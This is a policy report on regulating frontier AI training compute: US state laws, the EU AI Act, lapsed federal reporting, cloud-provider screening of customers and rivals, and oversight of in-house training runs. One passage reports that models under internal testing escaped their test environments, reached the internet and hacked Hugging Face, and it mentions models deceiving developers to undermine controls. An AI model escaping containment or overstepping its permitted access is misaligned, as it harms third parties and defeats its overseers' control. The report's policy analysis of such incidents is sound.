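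| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Very probably the same |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
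| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

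### The federal reports that ended in January 2025

These laws focus on models. For a little over a year, the US government also had a rule for the machines, section 4.2(a) of Biden's Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense.

Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

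Section 4.2(a) also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its location and total computing power. This duty applied whether or not the owner had customers, so Meta and xAI would have had to report a large enough cluster even though neither rented out capacity at the time.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. An American company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

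The cutoff for a large cluster was again 10^20 operations a second. xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, could perform roughly 3 × 10^20 in the 16-bit format, three times the cutoff if all of its chips formed one cluster. Microsoft's 16,000 GB200s for MAI-Base-2 could perform only about 0.4 × 10^20, which is below the cutoff even when doubled for the faster 8-bit format. The training run also used well under 10^26 operations in total, so the proposal would not have covered this in-house run by either measure unless the chips belonged to a larger linked cluster.

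President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never made its proposal final. No court had struck down the reporting requirement, and the Defense Production Act remained in place. The federal government has since opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If Washington writes its own rules, they could replace some state duties. Illinois, for example, has a process for accepting compliance with equivalent or stricter federal requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

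### Developers whose runs stay below 10^26

A company whose largest training run is below 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer under SB 53 unless it has started a run that it intends to take past that level. The capability of its models does not affect this.

Microsoft may fall outside SB 53 because MAI-Base-2 may be below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Pre-training took roughly 2.4 × 10^25. Later training also counts, but it would have to use more than three times as much compute as pre-training to bring the total to 10^26. Unless Microsoft has trained or started training a larger model, SB 53 does not require it to publish a framework, and California could not fine it for breaking the one it has published voluntarily. MAI-Base-2 is above the EU threshold, so Microsoft has to notify the Commission if it offers the model in Europe.

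A single very large training run makes a company subject to the state laws without extending them to its smaller models. Kaplan stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so most of them are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded that threshold. SB 53 would then require a transparency report for that model but not for the others, including some that advanced the frontier.

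A developer could also use a very large model to generate training data for a smaller one. SB 53 counts the computing power used to train and later modify the smaller model, but does not mention the computing power used to generate the data. The EU counts more broadly, which makes this gap harder to exploit.

Anthropic considers the 10^26 FLOPs threshold too high. Co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that relying on this threshold alone can miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10^25 since June 2026 (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

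Because a fixed threshold will become outdated, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. But only the legislature can change them. The Commission has more flexibility under the EU Act because it can designate a particular model without waiting for a new threshold.

### Models that never leave the company

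Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so if Google used a new model only to write its own software, it would not have to publish a transparency report. The model would count as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and several duties would still apply.

In its published framework, Google would have to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It would also have to cover how it secures unreleased weights and how it reviews a model before using it extensively internally. A large frontier developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office.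 The state keeps these summaries confidential.

The public therefore learns less about an internal model than about a released one, but the state can learn something about both. New York requires the same framework as California, and the Illinois framework also covers internal use, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *IL SB0315* (2026).

An incident has already tested the California law. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. No disclosure rule required OpenAI to make the hack public, but it did so voluntarily, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state considered the hack to fall below the law's reporting threshold,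 according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. They must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Finally, they must report a model that deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A hack that exposes confidential data without hurting anyone will usually fit none of these categories.

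According to IT之家, McCandlish instead attributes the gap to the law's reliance on the compute threshold. That may also be true, if the models involved were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But lowering the threshold would not have been enough, because the definition of an incident would still have excluded most hacks of this kind. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to serious incidents during training and evaluation. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed the company over a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026)).

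The EU's position on internal models is less clear. Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97, an explanatory passage, also exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

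A model behind a product counts as on the market even if customers never access it directly. If Meta used a new Muse model to run an Instagram feature in Europe, it could not call the model internal. The exemption is strongest for a model that an American company uses only in the United States, such as to automate its own AI research. Courts can use a recital to interpret the Act, but a recital cannot by itself extend the Act to a model that the company never brings to Europe in any form.

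The early notice to the Commission has the same weakness. If Google plans to sell a model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission when it learns that the training will exceed 10^25 operations, but it can argue that the run is still research if it has not decided what to do with the model. The Commission was stricter in its July 2025 guidelines, where it expected developers to estimate a model's compute before the main pre-training run begins. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's courts can settle the question.

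### Who checks the compute figure

SB 53 does not require a developer to report how much compute it used to train a model. The developer's transparency report must cover other details, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. New York requires the same information in its reports, and Illinois does not appear to require a compute figure either. Each company calculates privately whether it has exceeded 10^26 operations, and does not have to tell anyone if it concludes that it hasn't.

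A company could therefore make every counting choice in its own favor and conclude in good faith that it is below the threshold. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

California at least recognizes the difficulty by requiring its Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether people outside the company could verify that a developer or model is covered. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It also concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and treats which companies the law should cover as something the state has yet to decide.

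Illinois's auditors could check more, but their job is to determine whether a large frontier developer follows its own framework. They begin work only after a company has accepted that the law applies to it. A company that puts its largest training run at 0.9 × 10^26 operations would not hire an auditor, even if the correct figure were 1.1 × 10^26.

The developer also hires the auditor, much as the industrial plants in India hired the people who measured their pollution. Illinois tries to limit this conflict of interest. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must appear within 30 days, according to a guide by the software distributor Carahsoft. Even under these rules, a strict auditor risks losing next year's contract. California has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, with a full registry by January 2029, but the laws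 do not yet require any audits (de Boer, in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

The EU comes closest to checking a developer's compute figure. Developers must record the compute and training time in their technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. The Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate compute from its chips or from the model's design, if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A model estimated at 0.8 × 10^25 operations could therefore be slightly above the 10^25 threshold.

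If the Commission doubted Google's figure for a Gemini model, it could demand more information, presumably including scheduling logs, and fine Google for a misleading answer. Those logs would still come from Google. If a developer trained a model on rented machines, the Commission could also ask the cloud provider for its billing records, but the Act does not require the provider to supply them.

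Outsiders are better at checking what a company has published. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. The group could make this accusation because OpenAI's commitments were public, but it could not have noticed a missing compute figure that no company has to publish. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's had a drawback.

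Employees are the remaining check. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the state. An engineer who schedules chips could reveal that a training run had exceeded 10^26 operations while the company published no framework. SB 53 may not cover that engineer, but California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees.

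### These duties and the purposes of customer verification

Customer verification is meant to establish who is training a large model, how much compute the training takes and what it is for, and to make it possible to stop the training. The table shows how far each set of developer duties serves these purposes.

| Rule | Who is training | How much compute | What for | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
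| EU AI Act | Yes, through notification and a public list of models | Yes, but the developer supplies the figure | Yes, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but cannot clearly halt training |
| California SB 53 | Indirectly, when a large developer publishes its framework | No, only the developer's own judgment that it is above 10^26 | Intended uses, at release | No, only penalties |
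| New York RAISE Act | Yes, through a statement before development in the state | No, as in California | Intended uses, at release | No, mainly penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, through a disclosure statement | Apparently not | Probably intended uses, at release | No, mainly penalties |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(a), and the 2024 BIS proposal (both ended) | Yes, including owners of large clusters | Partly: runs above 10^26 and the capacity of each large cluster | Partly, through reports on planned training | No |

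## Do governments need to screen developers they already know?

The US government already knows which American companies train frontier models. It knows much less about their individual training runs, and it has no clear legal power to stop a run. Whether cloud providers should screen these companies therefore depends on what the screening is for.

### The case against

Frontier developers are few and well known. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the others. These companies announce their models publicly, and most must report to European or state regulators. Many also deal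 with federal officials. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to a Commerce Department center for security testing.

Governments want customer verification mainly to find users who are foreign, disguised or unknown. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government. The university used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and this became known only when Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. An identity check might have caught it much earlier. Neither Google nor the government would learn anything new from the same check on Google's own laboratory.

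Heim and Egan, two leading supporters of KYC, made a similar distinction in a December 2023 comment to BIS. They wanted to use the checks mainly to identify and restrict entities of concern, while American developers would report their own training and safety tests under Biden's executive order, which was still in force at the time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus regulation on the known companies. Their law would apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute, and regulators would look at the company's conduct as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets. They are skeptical of measuring individual training runs, because companies could count in ways that favor them, for instance by leaving out work lost when a run fails and restarts. They expect that audits to prevent this would place a large burden on both regulators and companies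 without a matching gain in safety.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the costs of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule on foreign cloud customers outweighed the benefits, and that the rule could divert resources from catching real attackers. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, predicted in its *Commerce Comment Letter CCC on Required KYC for Cloud Customers* (2024) that the rule's demands for personal information would drive most Americans away from domestic services.

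Together, these critics' points make a strong argument against screening in-house training, though the critics were not writing about it. Google would spend money collecting facts about itself that the government could get by asking, and the officials who read its reports would have less time to look for customers like Shenzhen University.

### The case for

Heim and colleagues are the clearest supporters of screening domestic developers. They point out that governments mostly depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and that Biden's order required developers to report large training runs but included no way to check those reports. They therefore suggest that providers verify American as well as foreign customers who develop frontier models, and keep records that could be used to check the developers' reports. Providers would not have to send all of this information to the government,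 and could instead report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

Outsiders know little about a company's training runs, even when the company is well known. For example, they typically overestimated the training compute of Anthropic, one of the best-known AI developers.

A provider's records could also show that a report is late. Suppose a developer rents 60,000 H100s from March 1 to train a model for the European market. At 34% utilization, the run would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations on March 6, and the developer would have to notify the Commission by March 20. If it waited until June and claimed that the run had just begun, the provider's records of chip-hours would cast doubt on that claim, provided the Commission could get them. The developer might answer that it had spent the spring on small experiments. The provider would then need its network traffic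 data to tell those experiments from one large training run.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how officials could audit such records. Twice a year, providers would report each customer's total compute to BIS or an accredited auditor, along with supporting billing and usage records. The audits could also draw on logs of which clusters each customer had. They designed the audits for customers whose compute the government might limit, but providers have the same kinds of records on OpenAI and Anthropic. Two reports a year would be too infrequent to give warning of a training run, though, because a run as short as MAI-Base-2's 38 days could start and finish between reports.

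*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that nobody can verify or enforce compute thresholds and reporting duties without visibility into how companies use compute. This argument supports customer checks only for developers that rent computing capacity. A check would not provide that visibility for a Gemini run on Google's own machines, where Google keeps the records itself.

### New companies and fair competition

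A list of well-known developers soon goes out of date. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it rented computing capacity from Oracle while building its own data centers. If Oracle had screened its large domestic customers, it could have told the government about a new frontier developer at that stage. But Oracle's screening would have stopped covering xAI's training as the work moved to xAI's own data center in Memphis.

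The next newcomer may be harder to notice than a company owned by Musk. A well-funded start-up could raise the roughly $200 million that a training run like MAI-Base-2's costs.

Providers could find such companies without questioning every new customer, which the 2024 proposal would have required. Under a domestic scheme with a high compute threshold, only the few largest users would have to provide documents, so most of the Consumer Choice Center's objection would not apply.

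Supporters can also argue that exempting known firms would be unfair, because newcomers would then face checks that Google did not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the White House's unpublished framework for testing frontier models. The White House let the big companies read the rules but largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

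An exemption for in-house training would favor companies rich enough to own their machines, even if it named none of them. The advantage would be small if screening only required a few forms, but larger if providers could delay a renter's training run while they investigated.

With a spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, a regulator would not need a list of names. But many start-ups do not publish what they spend on compute, so the regulator might have to ask their cloud providers.

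### The civil-liberties objection

In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Lu (2025) asks whether monitoring cloud customers would violate the US Constitution. The answer depends largely on what the government wants to know.

The Fourth Amendment protects against unreasonable searches by the government or by a company acting for it. Courts have usually treated cloud companies as private parties when they look for illegal material for their own business reasons. A law that forced providers to search customers' training data could turn those providers into agents of the government. Customers could then argue that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy, especially if they had encrypted the data and kept the keys.

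That argument is much weaker for chip-hours and payment details. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the phone numbers a person dials, because the caller has already given them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of compute use the same way.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Lu thinks courts would probably accept a duty to report plain facts, such as when a run took place and how much compute it used. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help with malicious activity would be riskier, because the provider would have to give an opinion. A duty to write software that decrypts customers' data would also be riskier. Apple resisted a similar demand in 2016, when the FBI wanted help getting into a shooter's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before the courts settled the question.

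Most of these problems disappear when Google trains on its own machines. Google has no customer's data to search, and it can read its own data without breaking a promise to anyone. A regulator could therefore examine the content of an in-house run with fewer constitutional difficulties than it would face with a rented one, though it has less outside evidence to check that content against.

Google would still have rights of its own. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, because the hotels had no chance to seek a neutral review first. A law that let officials read Google's training logs without giving it that chance could be struck down for the same reason.

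Google could also object to a duty to declare its own model dangerous. Such a declaration would still be an opinion, though a better-informed one than a cloud provider could give about a customer's model. The training data might also contain personal information about people who have never been cloud customers.

A reporting rule limited to dates, chip-hours and numbers of operations would avoid nearly all of these objections, for both rented and in-house training runs. Lu recommends such limits but acknowledges that monitoring becomes less useful as regulators receive less information.

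### Identifying developers

Opponents of screening are right that governments don't need it to identify well-known developers. But governments still have to find companies they don't yet know about, which is a good reason for cloud providers to verify unfamiliar customers above a high compute threshold.

### Verifying what developers report

Journalists, rivals and watchdogs pay attention to a famous company, and officials know whom to call there. But outsiders can check only what they can see, so they cannot tell from a company's fame whether its reports are accurate.

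Several proposals would have governments check the known companies more closely. GovAI's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta need direct supervision because no other form of regulation would be adequate. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover only a handful of well-funded developers. Government examiners would inspect each one continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

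Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the government to understand the risks of frontier AI better, and their approach allows strict requirements. They differ from Heim and colleagues mainly over what regulators should measure. When a developer rents computing capacity, its provider's records would be easy to add to either approach, but the government still needs another way to check the reports of a company that trains in-house.

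### Stopping a run

A government can easily give orders to a company it knows. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both, according to the Center for American Progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. In both cases, the government dealt directly with the developer and did not need a cloud provider to cut anyone off.

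The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system that Congress never explicitly authorized. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far it extends. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

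The June orders concerned finished models. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so it is uncertain whether the department could use them against a company that trains a model in Arizona and shares it with no one. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the government had no explicit authority to require providers to stop a foreign customer, let alone an American one, from training a model that might later be misused.

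ARI wants Congress to create an emergency power over the developers themselves. Senior officials could halt a model's development at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* instead suggests connecting KYC to licenses or a pause mechanism, so that only approved users could get enough compute to train a frontier model. A government could then stop a training run on a rented cluster through the cloud provider, but because Google trains on its own computing capacity, the government would have to rely on Google to stop its own run.

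If Congress did create such a power, a company with offices, staff and shareholders in the United States would probably obey a court order, even if no provider could cut off its chips. Timing would be a bigger problem. Officials could stop a 38-day run only if they learned of it within the first few weeks, and they would usually have to rely on the developer to tell them about an in-house run.

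## Can a cloud company fairly screen the rivals that rent from it?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models that compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent computing capacity from them. Under provider screening, the cloud companies would ask these rivals what they plan to train, when, and with how much compute. The cloud companies' own labs would not give any competitor the same information. A cloud company could use this information to help its own models compete, or apply the rules more strictly to a rival than to its other customers.

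### What billing shows and what screening would add

A cloud company already knows a large customer's chip-hours and an upper limit on that customer's compute from ordinary billing. It can use the same records to guess when a large training run began and ended.

The table compares this with what a provider would learn under a scheme like Egan and Heim's.

| What a rival might want to know | From routine business | From screening |
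|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and for how long | Yes | Nothing new |
| Purpose of the work | Whatever the customer tells the sales team | A statement in general terms, which the provider checks against usage |
| Compute used for one training run | A rough upper limit | A better estimate, if the provider analyzes power and traffic |
| Work on other companies' machines | No | Possibly, if providers share data to catch customers who split a run |
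| Code, training data and methods | No | No |

Sharing data between providers would be the most sensitive addition. Google could then learn how much Anthropic trains on Amazon's machines, which it cannot see from its own billing records.

Some cloud companies already know far more than either column shows, because they have invested in their customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over documents on three such partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes a cloud company that received weekly revenue trends from its partner. At least one partnership's contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. The report also quotes a favorable description of one partnership as a "crystal ball" for the infrastructure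 AI developers will need in future years.

Microsoft would therefore learn little from screening OpenAI that it could not already find out. A cloud company would learn more from screening a developer that rents chips without such a partnership, such as Meta renting from Google or a start-up renting from any of the three.

### Microsoft's private comparison with OpenAI

Microsoft privately compared MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's models, using technical information it holds about them. The comparison shows how a cloud company can use what it knows about a rival. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, told staff about it at a meeting on October 15, 2026. According to 凤凰网, the OpenAI models included one code-named "Spud", the base model behind GPT-5.6. Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI did not respond.

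Suleyman must have had a figure or an estimate for the compute used in OpenAI's training run to say that MAI-Base-2 took a quarter as much. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret, and screening would collect this kind of information. Once the press reported his remark, outsiders could estimate OpenAI's figure too. If pre-training MAI-Base-2 took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, as its published details suggest, OpenAI's run took roughly four times as many, or about 10^26.

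Microsoft got this knowledge through its partnership with OpenAI. No screening rule required OpenAI to provide it, and billing records could not have shown how well OpenAI's model predicts text. Microsoft may well have had permission to make the comparison, since FTC staff found that several partnerships gave cloud companies access to core technology, sometimes with the right to test it or sell products based on it. The case is therefore not evidence that Microsoft misuses customers' records, but it shows that a cloud company has a use for a rival's compute figures and that such figures can leak.

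Outsiders could not check the private comparison. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) noted that Microsoft had published no benchmarks to support it. In November, after OpenAI published results on a test of its own, Suleyman disclosed that Microsoft's model had scored 0.819 on that test, where lower is better. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he then described the model as "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a more modest claim than the one he had made to his staff.

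### What competition authorities found

The FTC staff listed the flow of sensitive information as one of three areas to watch. They were concerned that cloud companies could use this information to develop models that compete with their partners'. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another viewed its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. One company's documents mention the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

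These are the views of staff, who did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The documents date from September 2024 or earlier. According to the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the change of administration in January 2025 left the report's significance uncertain.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in the cloud market was not working well. *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the summary of its decision, puts Microsoft and Amazon at 30–40% each of the market for raw computing capacity in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google at 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers switch providers each year, partly because of technical differences and the fees for moving data out.

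The CMA also objected to Microsoft's software licensing. Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for a program than it charges some of its own cloud customers, and it withholds certain products from the two companies. The summary does not list misuse of customers' information among the harms.

The group that ran the investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose rules of conduct on them. The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to prioritize this, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains. Microsoft and Amazon had offered to lower the fees for moving data and to make their services work better with other clouds. The board instead announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, which could also address the licensing problem.

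In October, the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software and said more could be done to improve choice in cloud services (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It has until February 13, 2027, to make a final decision on Microsoft (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). The measures it has announced would make it easier for customers to leave a cloud company, but they do not restrict what that company may do with a rival's training plans.

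### Using a rival's information

Suppose Anthropic told Google in March that it would begin a 90-day training run in June. Google could expect a new Claude model in the autumn and bring forward a Gemini release. It could also charge more for extra chips, knowing that Anthropic would need them before the run ended.

A compute total alone is less useful. If Google learned that Anthropic had trained a strong model with half the compute Gemini needed, it would know that a better method existed but not what it was. Google might still assign more researchers to finding that method, or stop work on an approach that Anthropic had evidently improved on.

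The FTC's documents show that cloud companies want this kind of information, but the examples come from partnerships in which the developer had agreed to share it. The documents do not show a cloud company taking secrets from a customer's bills. A provider that did so would risk losing customers worth billions of dollars. It may also own part of the rival. Ehsan puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at $135 billion, so harming OpenAI would reduce the value of Microsoft's own investment.

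Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition because the proposals would cover only very large providers and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. But those are the customers that compete most directly with the provider's own laboratory.

### Being stricter with a rival

A provider that screens its customers has to judge whether a purpose sounds plausible, whether unusual traffic deserves a question, and whether to delay a job while it waits for the answer. A cloud company could suspend a rival quickly and be patient with everyone else without breaking any written rule.

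If Google suspended a cluster of 60,000 H100s for a week, it would lose about $58 million in rent at $50,000 per chip per year, the most that Anthropic may be paying SpaceX. The rival renting the cluster would lose a week of training, and perhaps its lead over Gemini. When chips are scarce, Google could also use the idle ones for its own teams. One cloud company studied by the FTC had considered that, if its AI partner ran out of money, it could rent the partner's capacity to others or use it internally.

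The CMA found that Microsoft licenses software to rival cloud companies on worse terms, even though they need it. This makes it more plausible that a cloud company would screen its rivals more strictly than its other customers. But licensing is a commercial matter, and a provider that abused a legal duty to screen would also have to answer to the agency that imposed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have some protection because they are large customers and rent from several clouds. Smaller rivals are more exposed. A start-up with a single provider cannot move a training run quickly, particularly if it has written its software for Google's or Amazon's own chips. Even OpenAI, which agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, was apparently still moving 17 months later, judging by changes to its public code.

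A cloud company could also be too lenient with a developer it has invested in. FTC staff say that such an investment may give a provider a reason to limit other developers' access to chips. The same provider might apply screening rules strictly to those developers while overlooking a doubtful answer from the one it partly owns.

### Separating the staff

The simplest safeguard is a compliance team that screens customers and is barred from passing what it learns to the company's own AI laboratory. The company would log who opens each file so an auditor could later look for leaks. Amazon accepted a similar restriction in 2022, when it promised the European Commission not to use non-public data about independent sellers on its marketplace to help its own competing retail business.

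Information barriers between the cloud business and the AI laboratory are weakest at the top, where the same executives oversee both. At Google, Sundar Pichai reportedly reviews compute use by project every week. Data center planners also need to know about large orders, whatever the compliance team does. In one partnership the FTC studied, the two companies placed engineers in each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

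Statements about separate teams can also be hard to verify. One cloud company said publicly that different teams decided on its investment in an AI developer and negotiated the developer's cloud contract. But the FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies may see such investments and cloud contracts as linked.

Separating the compliance team from the laboratory also does little to prevent the team from screening rivals more strictly than other customers, because it still works for a company that would gain from a rival's delay.

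### Reporting straight to the government

A developer could instead send its purpose, schedule and compute totals directly to a government agency, while the provider sent only chip counts and usage. The agency would check the two reports against each other, and the provider would learn almost nothing beyond what it needs for billing. If the agency also decided when to suspend a customer, the provider would have much less opportunity to treat rivals unfairly.

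The FTC's study suggests that companies can share secrets with a government without revealing them to each other. Five competing companies submitted confidential documents, and the agency blacked out or combined the sensitive details before it published the report. But the companies took until September 2024 to answer orders the agency sent that January. An agency overseeing training runs would need answers much faster, since Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days.

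The main drawback is that the provider could no longer spot a false story by itself. In the Larkfield example, Northgate's engineers would have no reason to find the traffic suspicious, because Larkfield would have told only the agency about its four models. The agency would need some of the traffic data and staff who could interpret it. It would also hold every leading developer's plans in one place, making it an attractive target for foreign hackers.

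Even so, this is the best of the four safeguards, because it deals with both harms and leaves the renter no worse off than a laboratory that reports on its own machines.

### Confidential computing

With confidential computing, the hardware encrypts a customer's code and data so that the company running the machines can't read them. The hardware can also issue a signed statement about the software it is running. Heim and colleagues think that, with further research, customers could use confidential computing to prove, for example, what kind of data a job uses.

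A renter could then answer a regulator's detailed questions without showing a rival its methods. But the provider would still know how many chips the renter used and for how long, because it needs that information for billing. The renter would also have to trust the hardware. If Anthropic trains on TPUs, for example, it has to trust that chips designed by Google will keep Google out. An independent laboratory could test the chips, though a flaw or back door in a complex chip is hard to find. Encryption also wouldn't stop a provider from enforcing its rules more strictly against rivals, since it can suspend a customer's account without reading the customer's code.

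### Limits on companies that run a cloud and compete on it

Governments can also restrict how a platform owner competes with the companies that depend on it. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a designated "gatekeeper" from using non-public data from its business customers to compete with them. The rule covers a cloud service only if the European Commission has designated that service, and breaches are hard to prove. If Google released a Gemini model three weeks early, for example, it would be hard to show that Anthropic's order for chips had influenced the timing, because Google could give many other reasons.

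A government could go further and forbid any company from owning both a large cloud and a frontier laboratory. Google Cloud would then have no models of its own to favor, and Google DeepMind would become an ordinary customer. Neither the FTC staff nor the CMA recommended this. A ban would break up a business that designs chips and models together, and the newly independent laboratory would have to raise billions of dollars for compute, quite possibly from the same cloud companies that already finance its rivals.

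## Which measures would bring in-house training under oversight?

An overseer can learn about a Gemini training run on Google's own chips only from Google's records, employees or machines. Seven measures could make this easier. They differ in what the overseer would learn, who could falsify that information, what legal authority they need, how much they cost and whether any government has tried them.

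### Treating internal teams as customers

Google Cloud could open an account for Google DeepMind and keep the same records on DeepMind as on Anthropic: the number of chips, the dates and a stated purpose. The government would decide what the records must contain and how long Google must keep them. The cost would be low, because cloud companies already track requests and usage to ration their chips. But Congress would probably have to pass a new law, and no government has tried this approach.

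Google would write both sides of the record, so it could change an entry later. Software can make that harder. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform to which engineers submit a model, a data set and training settings. During training, the platform records a hash of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, and it signs the finished record. If Google sent such hashes to an agency every day, the agency could detect a rewritten entry without learning anything about the models. The prototype handles only simple models trained on tables and images, and no such platform can reveal a run the company keeps off it.

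### How banking law handles the same problem

The idea of customer verification comes from banking, but a bank does not verify itself as a customer. US law instead limits a bank's dealings with affiliated companies and insiders, and examiners check that the bank complies.

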